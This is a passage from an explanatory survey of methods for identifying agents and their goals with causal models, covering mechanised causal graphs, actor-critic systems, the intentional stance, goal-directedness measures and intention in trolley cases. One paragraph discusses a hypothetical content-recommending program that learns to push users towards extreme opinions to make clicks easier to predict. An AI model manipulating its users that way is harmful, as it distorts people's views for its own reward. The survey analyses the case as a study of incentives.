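Suppose an investigator already knows there is an agent and wants to know its goal. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, describes what he calls the fundamental problem of inferring goals, which is that all the effects of an action occur together but the agent intends only some of them. Somebody who plays a sport loses weight, gets fit, may live longer and may win medals. An investigator who knew the causal graph perfectly still couldn't tell from it which of these effects the person wants.

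His solution is to block one effect and see whether the action continues. If athletes train less after a ban from competitions, medals were among their reasons for training. If they train as much as before, this is weaker evidence that medals were not, because athletes who want both medals and fitness might find fitness alone reason enough to continue.

The order in which we block effects also matters when one effect leads to another. In Compagno's graph, sport causes weight loss, which causes fitness, which causes a longer life. Preventing the weight loss would prevent all three, so if people then gave up sport, any of the three could have been the goal. Blocking the last effect first is more informative. If people would still play a sport that didn't lengthen their lives, but not one that also failed to make them fit, they probably want fitness.

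Compagno and Zennaro apply the same method to smoking (S), which causes both pleasure (P) and lung damage (D). The graph is P ← S → D, and the only independence it implies is that pleasure and damage are unrelated among people who smoke the same amount. This holds whether the agent responds to pleasure or to damage, so the check that detected somebody at the heater detects nobody here.

Without intervention, the simulated agent smokes if its pleasure is above 1, which happens about 60% of the time. Setting the damage to 0 doesn't change this rate, but setting the pleasure to 0 lowers it to 0%, so the agent evidently responds to pleasure.

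In this simulation, undisturbed data would also be enough for someone who knew both the graph and the strength of each effect. Smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure in the model, but smokers' average pleasure is about 2.1 higher than non-smokers', because the agent smokes mostly when its pleasure would be high anyway. The difference in damage is 0.3, exactly what smoking adds. Compagno and Zennaro leave discovering intentions from observations to future work, and the same rival explanation would arise there. A hidden trait that made people both cheerful and inclined to smoke would also make the difference in pleasure larger than smoking's own effect.

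The experiment that sets pleasure to 0 both prevents smoking from affecting pleasure and makes pleasure low. If the investigator set pleasure to 2 instead, smoking would still have no effect on it, but the simulated agent would smoke all the time, because its rule depends only on whether pleasure is above 1. A person who smoked to get pleasure would have no reason to smoke in either case. The experiment therefore shows which variable the agent responds to, but not that the agent smokes because smoking raises that variable.

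## Testing whether behaviour depends on its consequences

To find out whether somebody smokes because smoking raises their pleasure, we would have to change how smoking affects their pleasure, let them find out, and see whether they smoke less. Kenton and colleagues base a definition of agency on this kind of test. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock in the pipe is not an agent by this definition because it would not adapt, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

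The smoker that Compagno and Zennaro simulated is not an agent in this sense, because it would follow the same rule even if cigarettes made it miserable.

Decision theorists usually assume they know who is deciding and what that agent wants. Kenton and colleagues' definition assumes neither, because the tests are meant to discover both. Kenton and colleagues also think their definition fits Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. For example, a firm sets its price before anybody buys, yet the price depends on how customers will respond. Nothing travels backwards in time, because the firm relies on what it already knows about its customers.

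### Rules as variables

To express the definition in a causal model, we need variables for the rules that connect actions to their results. A mechanised causal model therefore adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. Its value is the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its parents. In the barometer model, the mechanism variable for the reading specifies how accurate the barometer is, so replacing the barometer with a worn one changes that variable's value. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's policy.

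Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another, but mechanised models allow arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from customers' demand to a firm's pricing policy means that the firm would price its goods differently if demand worked differently. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods which assume independent mechanisms may fail on data from systems that contain agents. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, but a firm may well change its pricing rule between markets.

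An ordinary causal graph can hide such a dependence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content and might learn to push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, no path then leads from the user's later opinions to the reward, so the program seems to have no incentive to change them. But the designers may have fitted the model to records of past users, whose opinions had shifted in response to recommendations. If people reacted to the content differently, the model would be different, and so would the program's policy. The ordinary graph doesn't show this dependence, because it looks the same however the designers obtained the model.

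It also matters whether a change comes before or after a system settles on its policy. A firm that learns of a change in demand before setting its price can adapt to it. If demand changes after the firm has committed to a price, the firm can't adapt, so its unchanged price is no evidence that it doesn't care about profit. In a mechanised model, a change that the system can adapt to ("pre-policy") is an intervention on a mechanism variable, while one that comes too late ("post-policy") is an intervention on an ordinary variable and leaves every mechanism unchanged.

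### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

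P(cheese | do(right)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left yields the cheese in the remaining 30% of cases. The table shows what happens if an investigator moves the cheese, makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, or does both.

| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
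|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left if only the ice or only the cheese changes, and go right if both do. A mouse that always goes right out of habit behaves like the cheese-seeking mouse in the first and last rows, but not in the other two.

The change has to be large enough to affect which choice is best. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right still yields the cheese 55% of the time, so a mouse that keeps choosing right may or may not be doing so for the cheese.

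The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. The investigator can put it in the same situation many times, with the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, and record the mouse's policy once the policy has stopped changing. Strictly, this would take infinitely many trials. If the investigator instead moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will go right as before, because it can't yet know that the cheese has moved.

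### Ends and means

The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the location of the cheese, but this doesn't establish what the mouse wants. It might want the cheese, or it might want to be in the right-hand square, where the cheese usually is.

To distinguish these possibilities, the investigator can give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The investigator then makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. A mouse that wanted to be on the right only to get cheese now has no reason to adjust, but one that wants to be there for its own sake will start choosing left, because that is now the best way to get there.

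A second test checks whether the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. The investigator cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, for instance by letting a coin decide where it ends up. A mouse that chooses in order to get the cheese then has no reason to respond when the cheese moves, but a nervous mouse that changes direction whenever somebody rearranges the cheese will still do so.

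Kenton and colleagues combine these tests. They call an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of another variable V "terminal" if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond to W's after the investigator cuts W off from everything W affects, and it must stop responding once the investigator cuts V off from everything V affects. V is then a decision, and W is something the agent wants for its own sake, which they call a utility. In the mouse example, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism for getting cheese to the mouse's policy.

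These labels depend on which variables the model includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what thermometer gets made, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits correctness, the blueprint is a decision that aims at a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, but something the procedure identifies as an end may turn out to be a means once someone adds another variable.

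### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that starts from experimental results and produces a diagram of the agents in a system:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair, and check whether the distribution of the other changes. If it changes under any of the fixed settings, draw an arrow.
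2. For each arrow between mechanism variables, make the two cuts and record whether the arrow is terminal.
3. For each terminal arrow, mark the decision and the utility it connects. If terminal arrows join several decisions and utilities into one group, assign the whole group to a single agent.

If no mechanism responds to any other, as in the barometer model, the result is an ordinary causal graph without agents.

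The procedure can require very many experiments. With 20 variables that have two settings each, the 18 outside a given pair have 262,144 combinations. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient methods exist. Kenton has also suggested merging variables. He expects this wouldn't affect whether the procedure finds any agents at all, but he has no results on it.

They prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions:

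- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its utilities connect them all into one group, and no such path connects the groups of different agents.
- Whatever the mechanisms are, every agent chooses what is best for it in every situation, given the policies of the others.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in some fixed order.
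- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows pointing into them.
- The investigator can make any variable depend on its parents by any deterministic rule, and the agents can find out about it.

The proof describes an experiment that would reveal each decision. Suppose the decision is a choice between 0 and 1. The investigator makes the variables between the decision and the utility copy the decision's value, and makes everything else independent of it. The utility is then 1 if the agent chooses 1, so the agent chooses 1. When the investigator reverses the last step, so that choosing 0 is better, the agent switches. If the investigator then cuts the decision off from its effects, every policy is equally good. The agent picks the first in its fixed order and no longer responds to changes in the utility, so the arrow is terminal.

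The theorem guarantees only that the procedure would correctly identify the agents in a system that already consists of rational agents. It doesn't guarantee that everything the procedure identifies is an agent. For example, a population of flowers might change colour over many generations when the local insects come to prefer a different colour. If colour no longer affected which flowers the insects visited, it would no longer respond to their preferences. The procedure would therefore label colour a decision and pollination a utility. Someone who thinks natural selection has no goals would consider this a mistake. The fourth assumption excludes such mistakes by requiring that only decisions behave this way.

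The procedure can also go wrong if the first assumption is false. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person and shares the person's utility, but can't directly observe what the person wants. The procedure assigns all the robot's and the person's decisions to a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices benefit it only through somebody else's response. Suppose a parent pays a child for tidying a room. The payment affects only the child's utility, and the parent's utility depends only on whether the room is tidy. The parent pays because it affects the child's policy, but if the investigator holds that policy fixed, paying has no effect on the tidiness, so the procedure doesn't identify the payment as a decision.

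Detecting a decision requires much weaker conditions than producing a correct diagram. The model must include the utility, or a variable through which the decision affects the utility, and whichever is included must matter enough to the agent to shape its policy. The investigator must be able to make changes that alter which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions, the procedure finds the decision but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

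### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent, because its rule doesn't adapt. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

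One might object that a thermostat acts for the sake of a certain temperature regardless of what its designers would have done. It passes Powers's test and seems to adapt to some changes in the heater. If the heater becomes half as powerful, the thermostat runs it for twice as long. If we call the running time its policy, then its policy has changed because the heater's effect changed.

But the thermostat would fail the test with the second cut. Suppose the heater no longer has any effect on the room and somebody else controls the temperature. The thermostat will still leave the heater on if they choose 15 degrees and off if they choose 25, because it responds to how warm the room is and not to whether heating would help.

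Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient. They reply that it's an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This seems right about where the thermostat's rule comes from. But their definition classifies a thermometer the same way as a thermostat, as an agent only together with its designer. Only the thermostat does anything to keep a room warm, and the definition misses this difference, which Powers's test would detect.

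In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. Engineers often stop the adjustment and go on using the policy as it is. A mouse that has learned to go right, and can no longer learn, will keep going right even if the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues say that such a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but that the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

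The frozen policy goes right only because going right brought cheese during training, so it may seem odd to deny that it aims at the cheese. Kenton and colleagues would again reply that the goal-directedness comes from the process that produced the policy. This answer is reasonable if we want to explain why the mouse goes right. But to predict what the mouse will do after the cheese moves, we have to consider the policy alone, because the goal that shaped it is a poor guide.

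The answer is less clear when a frozen policy includes a method of finding things out. A learner that has copied the habit of trying every switch in a new house will find the right one without further training, even if somebody has changed the wiring. Its rule for choosing actions from past observations stays the same, but the switch it settles on depends on what the switches do. The learner therefore adapts its policy if "policy" means the switch it settles on, but not if it means the rule.

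Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' forum post about their work, wrote that their definition of an agent works well when variables divide neatly into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In learning systems, this division depends partly on the model's timescale. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. In a model with separate variables for each round, the first round's payout influences the policy in the second. If we omit the first round's choice and payout and merge the two rounds' mechanism variables, this influence becomes an arrow from the machines' payout rule to the program's policy. The program then meets the definition.

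### Systems that don't know, and systems that adapt badly

A firm that hasn't heard about a change in demand will keep its old price, however much it cares about profit. Kenton and colleagues therefore require the investigator to make changes in a way that the system can respond to. But if a system doesn't adapt, somebody who believes it is an agent can always say that it didn't know about the change. This would make the claim impossible to refute, as when Sofia rejected every experiment that went against her model. Someone could defend the claim that the rock is an agent in the same way, by saying that it would have grown if it had known about the wider pipe.

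Kenton and colleagues answer that a mechanised model assumes a well-specified procedure for setting and measuring each mechanism variable. With people, the investigator can explain what has changed. With a mouse, the procedure might be 500 trials with the cheese in its new place. This answer works only if the investigator chooses the procedure before seeing the results. Even then, a mouse that hasn't adapted after 500 trials might adapt after 5,000, so a failure to adapt shows only that the mouse doesn't adapt under this procedure.

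Real agents also adapt imperfectly, whereas the theorem assumes that they always choose the best option. Suppose a mouse switches sides only if that raises its chance of getting the cheese by more than 20 percentage points. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.4, going right yields the cheese 45% of the time and going left 55%, so the mouse keeps going right. If q falls to 0.1, the difference is 40 points and it switches. The procedure needs only one response to draw an arrow, so it can still detect that this mouse adapts, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the rest of the diagram is correct.

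*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) allows for this by letting the modeller choose a standard of rationality, which specifies the policies an agent with a given utility might adopt in each situation. It might permit only the best policies, or any policy whose expected utility is within some amount ε of the best. The mouse just described meets the second standard with ε = 0.2. But with ε = 0.4, a mouse that always goes right also meets it in all four rows of the table. A more tolerant standard accommodates more real animals but makes it harder to distinguish an agent from an animal that acts out of habit.

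### An actor and a critic

Some reinforcement learning systems have two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. The system as a whole seems to aim at reward, even though neither component does so directly.

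Suppose an agent has two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time and action 0 does so 30% of the time. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If somebody swaps the two probabilities and both the actor and critic can adapt, the critic swaps its predictions and the actor chooses action 0. If somebody swaps the probabilities but holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor keeps choosing action 1.

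According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano pointed out a problem with this case in 2019. A diagram in which only the critic is an agent seems reasonable, but in it neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's predictions to its utility. A standard method for analysing incentives then implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, which is clearly wrong.

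Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is incorrect. Their procedure finds two agents, because the critic's policy responds to how actions affect the state, and the actor's policy responds to the critic's. The method for analysing incentives applies only to single agents, so it can't be used here. They add that a simpler diagram, with only the action, state and reward, represents the same system as one agent, and that the method gives the expected answer on this diagram.

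Jørgensen and colleagues object that this reply doesn't explain why the simpler diagram is legitimate. To justify it, they apply a condition like Cohen's test for simplified models to changes in mechanisms. A change in the detailed model must lead to the same probabilities as the corresponding change in the simpler model, and every change in the simpler model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model.

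The simpler model of the actor and critic meets this condition. The critic's prediction for each action equals that action's expected reward, no matter how actions affect the state or how the state affects the reward. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction, which is therefore the one with the highest expected reward. If we leave the critic out of the model, the rest behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises reward.

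This argument covers only changes the critic can adapt to. In the detailed model, it is easy to hold the critic's predictions fixed, but the simpler model has no equivalent intervention. The argument also assumes that the critic's predictions are perfect. If the critic consistently overestimated one action, the system might choose that action even when another would bring more reward. It would then be more accurate to say that the system pursues predicted reward.

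### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. A mechanism is an agent relative to these if it produces a policy that the standard permits for that utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are. On this definition everything is an agent, even the rock, because any policy is best for a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome.

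They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but, as stated, not the nervous mouse, which changes direction whenever somebody moves the cheese. The mouse's behaviour varies, and because it doesn't care about anything, every direction is equally good for it. Kenton and colleagues' second cut seems worth adding to the definition, because it would exclude this mouse.

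The definition applies to groups as well as individuals. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms that make up its decision responds to any other mechanism. For example, a pile of rocks is no more an agent than a single rock is. The result assumes that the simplified model doesn't merge different inputs to the group's decision. If it did, the group might seem to respond to a change when only its mix of inputs had changed.

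Two agents with the same goal may not behave like a single agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so they may settle for 1 each. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair would do the same if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would then respond in the best way. Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats agents with a shared utility as a single agent in either case, and they hope to correct this in future work.

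A group can also behave like a single agent to a greater or lesser degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the resulting pollution by treating each country as an agent with its own utility. The table compares the average error of these predictions, summed over the countries, with the error from assuming that pollution does not change.

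| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if pollution stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to encourage citizens to report their preferences honestly, then picks the level of pollution that gives them the greatest total utility. A country with this rule is exactly equivalent to a single agent, so the small error comes from estimating its utility. Under the median rule, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes, and treating it as an agent is still a good approximation. Under the third rule, a random citizen decides, and treating the country as an agent is worse than assuming nothing changes. The selected citizen still pursues a goal, but a different citizen may decide next time, so the country has no stable goal.

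### Changes that only some agents see

Earlier work on systems with several agents assumed that either all the agents know about a change before they choose their policies or none of them do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about a different set of changes. For instance, a job applicant may have another offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed.

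Their method orders the changes so that each agent chooses when the model matches what that agent knows. Once an agent has chosen, its policy stays fixed while further changes take effect. Matching what each agent knows may require undoing a change and making it again later. The method includes, as special cases, changes that every agent knows about and changes that no agent knows about.

Mishra and colleagues apply it to the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob both cooperate, each spends one year in jail. If both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other spends five years. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both defect and spend four years in jail between them.

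Suppose Alice, but not Bob, hears that they will both go free if they both cooperate. If she expects Bob to cooperate, cooperating is now as good for her as defecting. Bob's reasons haven't changed, so he defects. If Alice chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, their expected total is 4.5 years in jail, which is more than it would have been without the offer.

Mishra and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. In the first, Bob chooses, the sentences change, and then Alice chooses. In the second, the sentences change before Alice chooses and change back before Bob does, so Alice is mistaken about them. She has the same information and adopts the same policy in both cases, although the offer is genuine only in the first. An agent therefore adapts to what it has learned about the consequences of its actions, which may be false.

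An investigator can use this to find out what an agent responds to. If Alice and Bob both hear about the new sentences and Bob changes his policy, he may be responding to the sentences or to what he now expects Alice to do. If the investigator changes only Bob's sentences and tells only him, Alice's policy stays the same, so any change in Bob's policy must be a response to his own sentences.

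## How much of a goal is in the system and how much in the observer

Even if Bob is responding only to his own sentences, he may want to spend as little time in jail as possible, or he may only want to be out in time for a wedding in 18 months. Further offers could separate these goals, since a Bob who cares only about the wedding would be indifferent between two years and five. No offer could separate a Bob who values each year in jail at −1 from one who values it at −2, because both would always make the same choices. That seems harmless, because the two numbers represent the same goal. It is more troubling if quite different goals, each combined with suitable beliefs, would lead to the same choices in every possible test.

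### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those desires.

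*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and the go-playing program AlphaGo. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so a physical description is simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the part of AlphaGo that chooses moves directly, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

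In these examples, the usefulness of attributing a goal depends on who is predicting as well as on the system. Someone who could do AlphaGo's calculations in their head could predict its moves without attributing a goal to it.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems an observer can consistently treat as if they had goals and beliefs. A system here is anything that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step, possibly at random. The observer describes the system's supposed state of mind with a "teleo-environment", an imaginary environment that receives the system's outputs, returns inputs, and registers a success or no success at each step. The system can't see whether a success has been registered. The imaginary environment represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and the successes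 represent what it wants. The description fits if no other way of behaving would give a higher probability of at least one success.

Every system fits any teleo-environment in which success never occurs, because no behaviour does better there than any other. A deterministic system also fits a teleo-environment that no other system fits. In this environment, success is possible only while the system produces exactly the outputs that it does produce, and a single different output makes success permanently impossible. We can therefore attribute a goal even to the rock in the pipe, namely one that can be achieved only by lying still.

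A system that behaves randomly is never the only optimal system for a teleo-environment. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, and the observer's teleo-environment gives success with probability l after left and r after right. The mouse then succeeds with probability ½l + ½r. If l and r differ, a mouse that always picks the better side does better. If they are equal, a mouse that always goes left does just as well. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that, in general, a system is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

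More experiments on the system wouldn't narrow the choice, because the framework assumes that the observer already knows their results. It represents a system by its whole policy, which gives the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur. In Pearl's terms, the observer knows how the outputs respond to every setting of the inputs. A mouse can detect that somebody has moved the cheese only through its senses, so its policy already includes its reaction. The policy doesn't include what a different training process or designer would have produced, and that information matters for the definition that identifies agents by how they adapt.

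Many descriptions fit the same behavior because the observer can choose which beliefs to attribute to the agent, as well as which goal. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want cheese and believe that its legs take it where it intends to go, or it may want to avoid cheese, believe that its legs carry it the wrong way, and dismiss all contrary evidence as illusion.

McGregor and colleagues prove that any description that fits a system now can be updated into one that fits at the next step, so requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns doesn't exclude the stranger descriptions. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded, whether or not it has. Suppose an agent's first move succeeded with probability 0.9, and the agent can't tell whether it did. Action A would now bring a second success if the first move worked,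 and action B would bring a first success if it didn't. An agent that needs only one success should choose B, because A works only if the agent has already succeeded. An observer who updates the agent's supposed beliefs by this rule will describe it as certain that its first move failed, although its evidence suggests that the move probably succeeded.

The results change if the observer considers only systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two exits that look alike, and can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she turns off with probability ½ at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy without memory does as well, so the only optimal policy for this goal is a random one. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits might help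 to explain why some attributions are more natural than others, though their framework can't currently rank them.

### Ranking descriptions by length

In the general form of their theory, Orseau and colleagues give a description ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This counts heavily against saying that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does, because stating that goal requires listing the system's behaviour.

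"Agents and Devices" compares two kinds of description of a system. A "device" is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly does what best achieves that goal. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of ½, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the system's behaviour.

Their experiments use a simplified version of this, where a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent that tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The figures below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to the triangle's moves, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

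| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

In the second row, the difference of 6.85 means an agent is about 940 times as probable as a device. The slow route in the third row is even stronger evidence of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

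The fifth result depends on the observer's choice to let an agent switch goals occasionally, which gives the figure of 30.3. If agents have to keep a single goal, the figure rises to 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device. The observer also lists only the balloons as goals, so the triangle that turns at walls cannot count as an agent that wants to avoid walls.

The choice of language for describing devices also matters. In a language that can express any computable rule, "work out the best move for winning at go, and play it" is a device description. It is longer than the goal alone only by the length of a general planning program, which is the same for every goal, so the advantage of calling something an agent has a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need. But if agents' planning time isn't penalised too, almost everything may look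 like an agent, so they also suggest lowering the starting weights of goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but nothing about the triangle determines how large they should be.

### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices, compared with guessing at random. A goal alone predicts nothing until we say how good the system is at pursuing it. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, which adds as few assumptions as possible. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

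π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × EU(d, s)),

where s is the situation that the system observes, d is an option and EU(d, s) is the expected utility of that option in that situation. If β is 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain, and if β is very negative, the worst one does. "Maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG, is the score of whichever β predicts best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ].

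Here π is the system's actual policy, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the situations and choices that occur under π. With several decisions, one adds up their terms.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its hypothetical utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is log 2, because e^β / (e^β + e^−β) is then 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

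0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table, whose last column uses utilities that depend only on where the mouse ends up.

| Mouse | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for its position |
|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
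| always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The maximum score for two options is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets this score because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and reliable failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliable success. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If the mouse's utility is the same with or without the cheese, both options have the same expected utility. Then π_β is a coin toss for every β, the two logarithms cancel, and every policy scores zero. The constant utilities that trivially make everything an agent therefore give a score of zero. Jørgensen and colleagues note that attributing such a goal makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. Doubling all utilities does not change the score, because halving β cancels the effect, so the two Bobs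 who differ only in scale score the same.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For the cheese, there are effectively three candidates, which are wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. Larger problems require a search. MacDermott and colleagues ran one in a small grid world where a policy had to reach a goal region next to a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since more policies do well when the goal is easy. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the intended one. The search can also miss the best candidate. For the one-square region, it found a score of 34.3, below the intended goal's 37.8.

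The scores depend on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utilities is rich enough, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would mean little. The scores also depend on the conditions under which the agent is observed. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that went right would score 0.69 for both the cheese and its position, and the observer would have to move the cheese to tell the two goals apart. MacDermott and colleagues leave the extension to such interventions for future work. Even the existing measure requires more than a recording of the agent's behaviour, because the observer must be able to find out what other policies would achieve.

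Their measure also can't reliably separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse wants cheese only in order to be full an hour later, and its choice affects how full it is only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure must then score the cheese at least as high as being full.

### Intended effects and side effects

Two effects that always occur together get the same score. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one man. A bystander who always pulls the lever scores 0.69 both for whether the five live and for whether the man dies. Most of us would still say that the bystander intends only to save the five.

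Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an action if the agent would not have performed the action had it not affected that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, given probabilities for how the world works.

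The definition also applies to a variant in which the siding loops back to the main track, so the trolley would still reach the five if the man's body didn't stop it. Suppose each death has a utility of −1. The table gives the utility of pulling the lever and then of leaving it alone.

| Model | Siding | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| as described | −1, −5 | −1, −5 |
| the five live whatever the bystander does | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
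| the trolley never hits the man | 0, −5 | −5, −5 |

If the five were safe anyway, the bystander would leave the lever alone in both versions, so saving them is intended in both. If the trolley never hit the man, the bystander would still pull the lever in the siding version, so his death is a side effect there. In the loop version, pulling would then achieve nothing, and even the slightest effort would be a reason not to pull, so hitting the man is an intended means. This fits people's typical judgment that pulling the lever is less permissible in the loop version.

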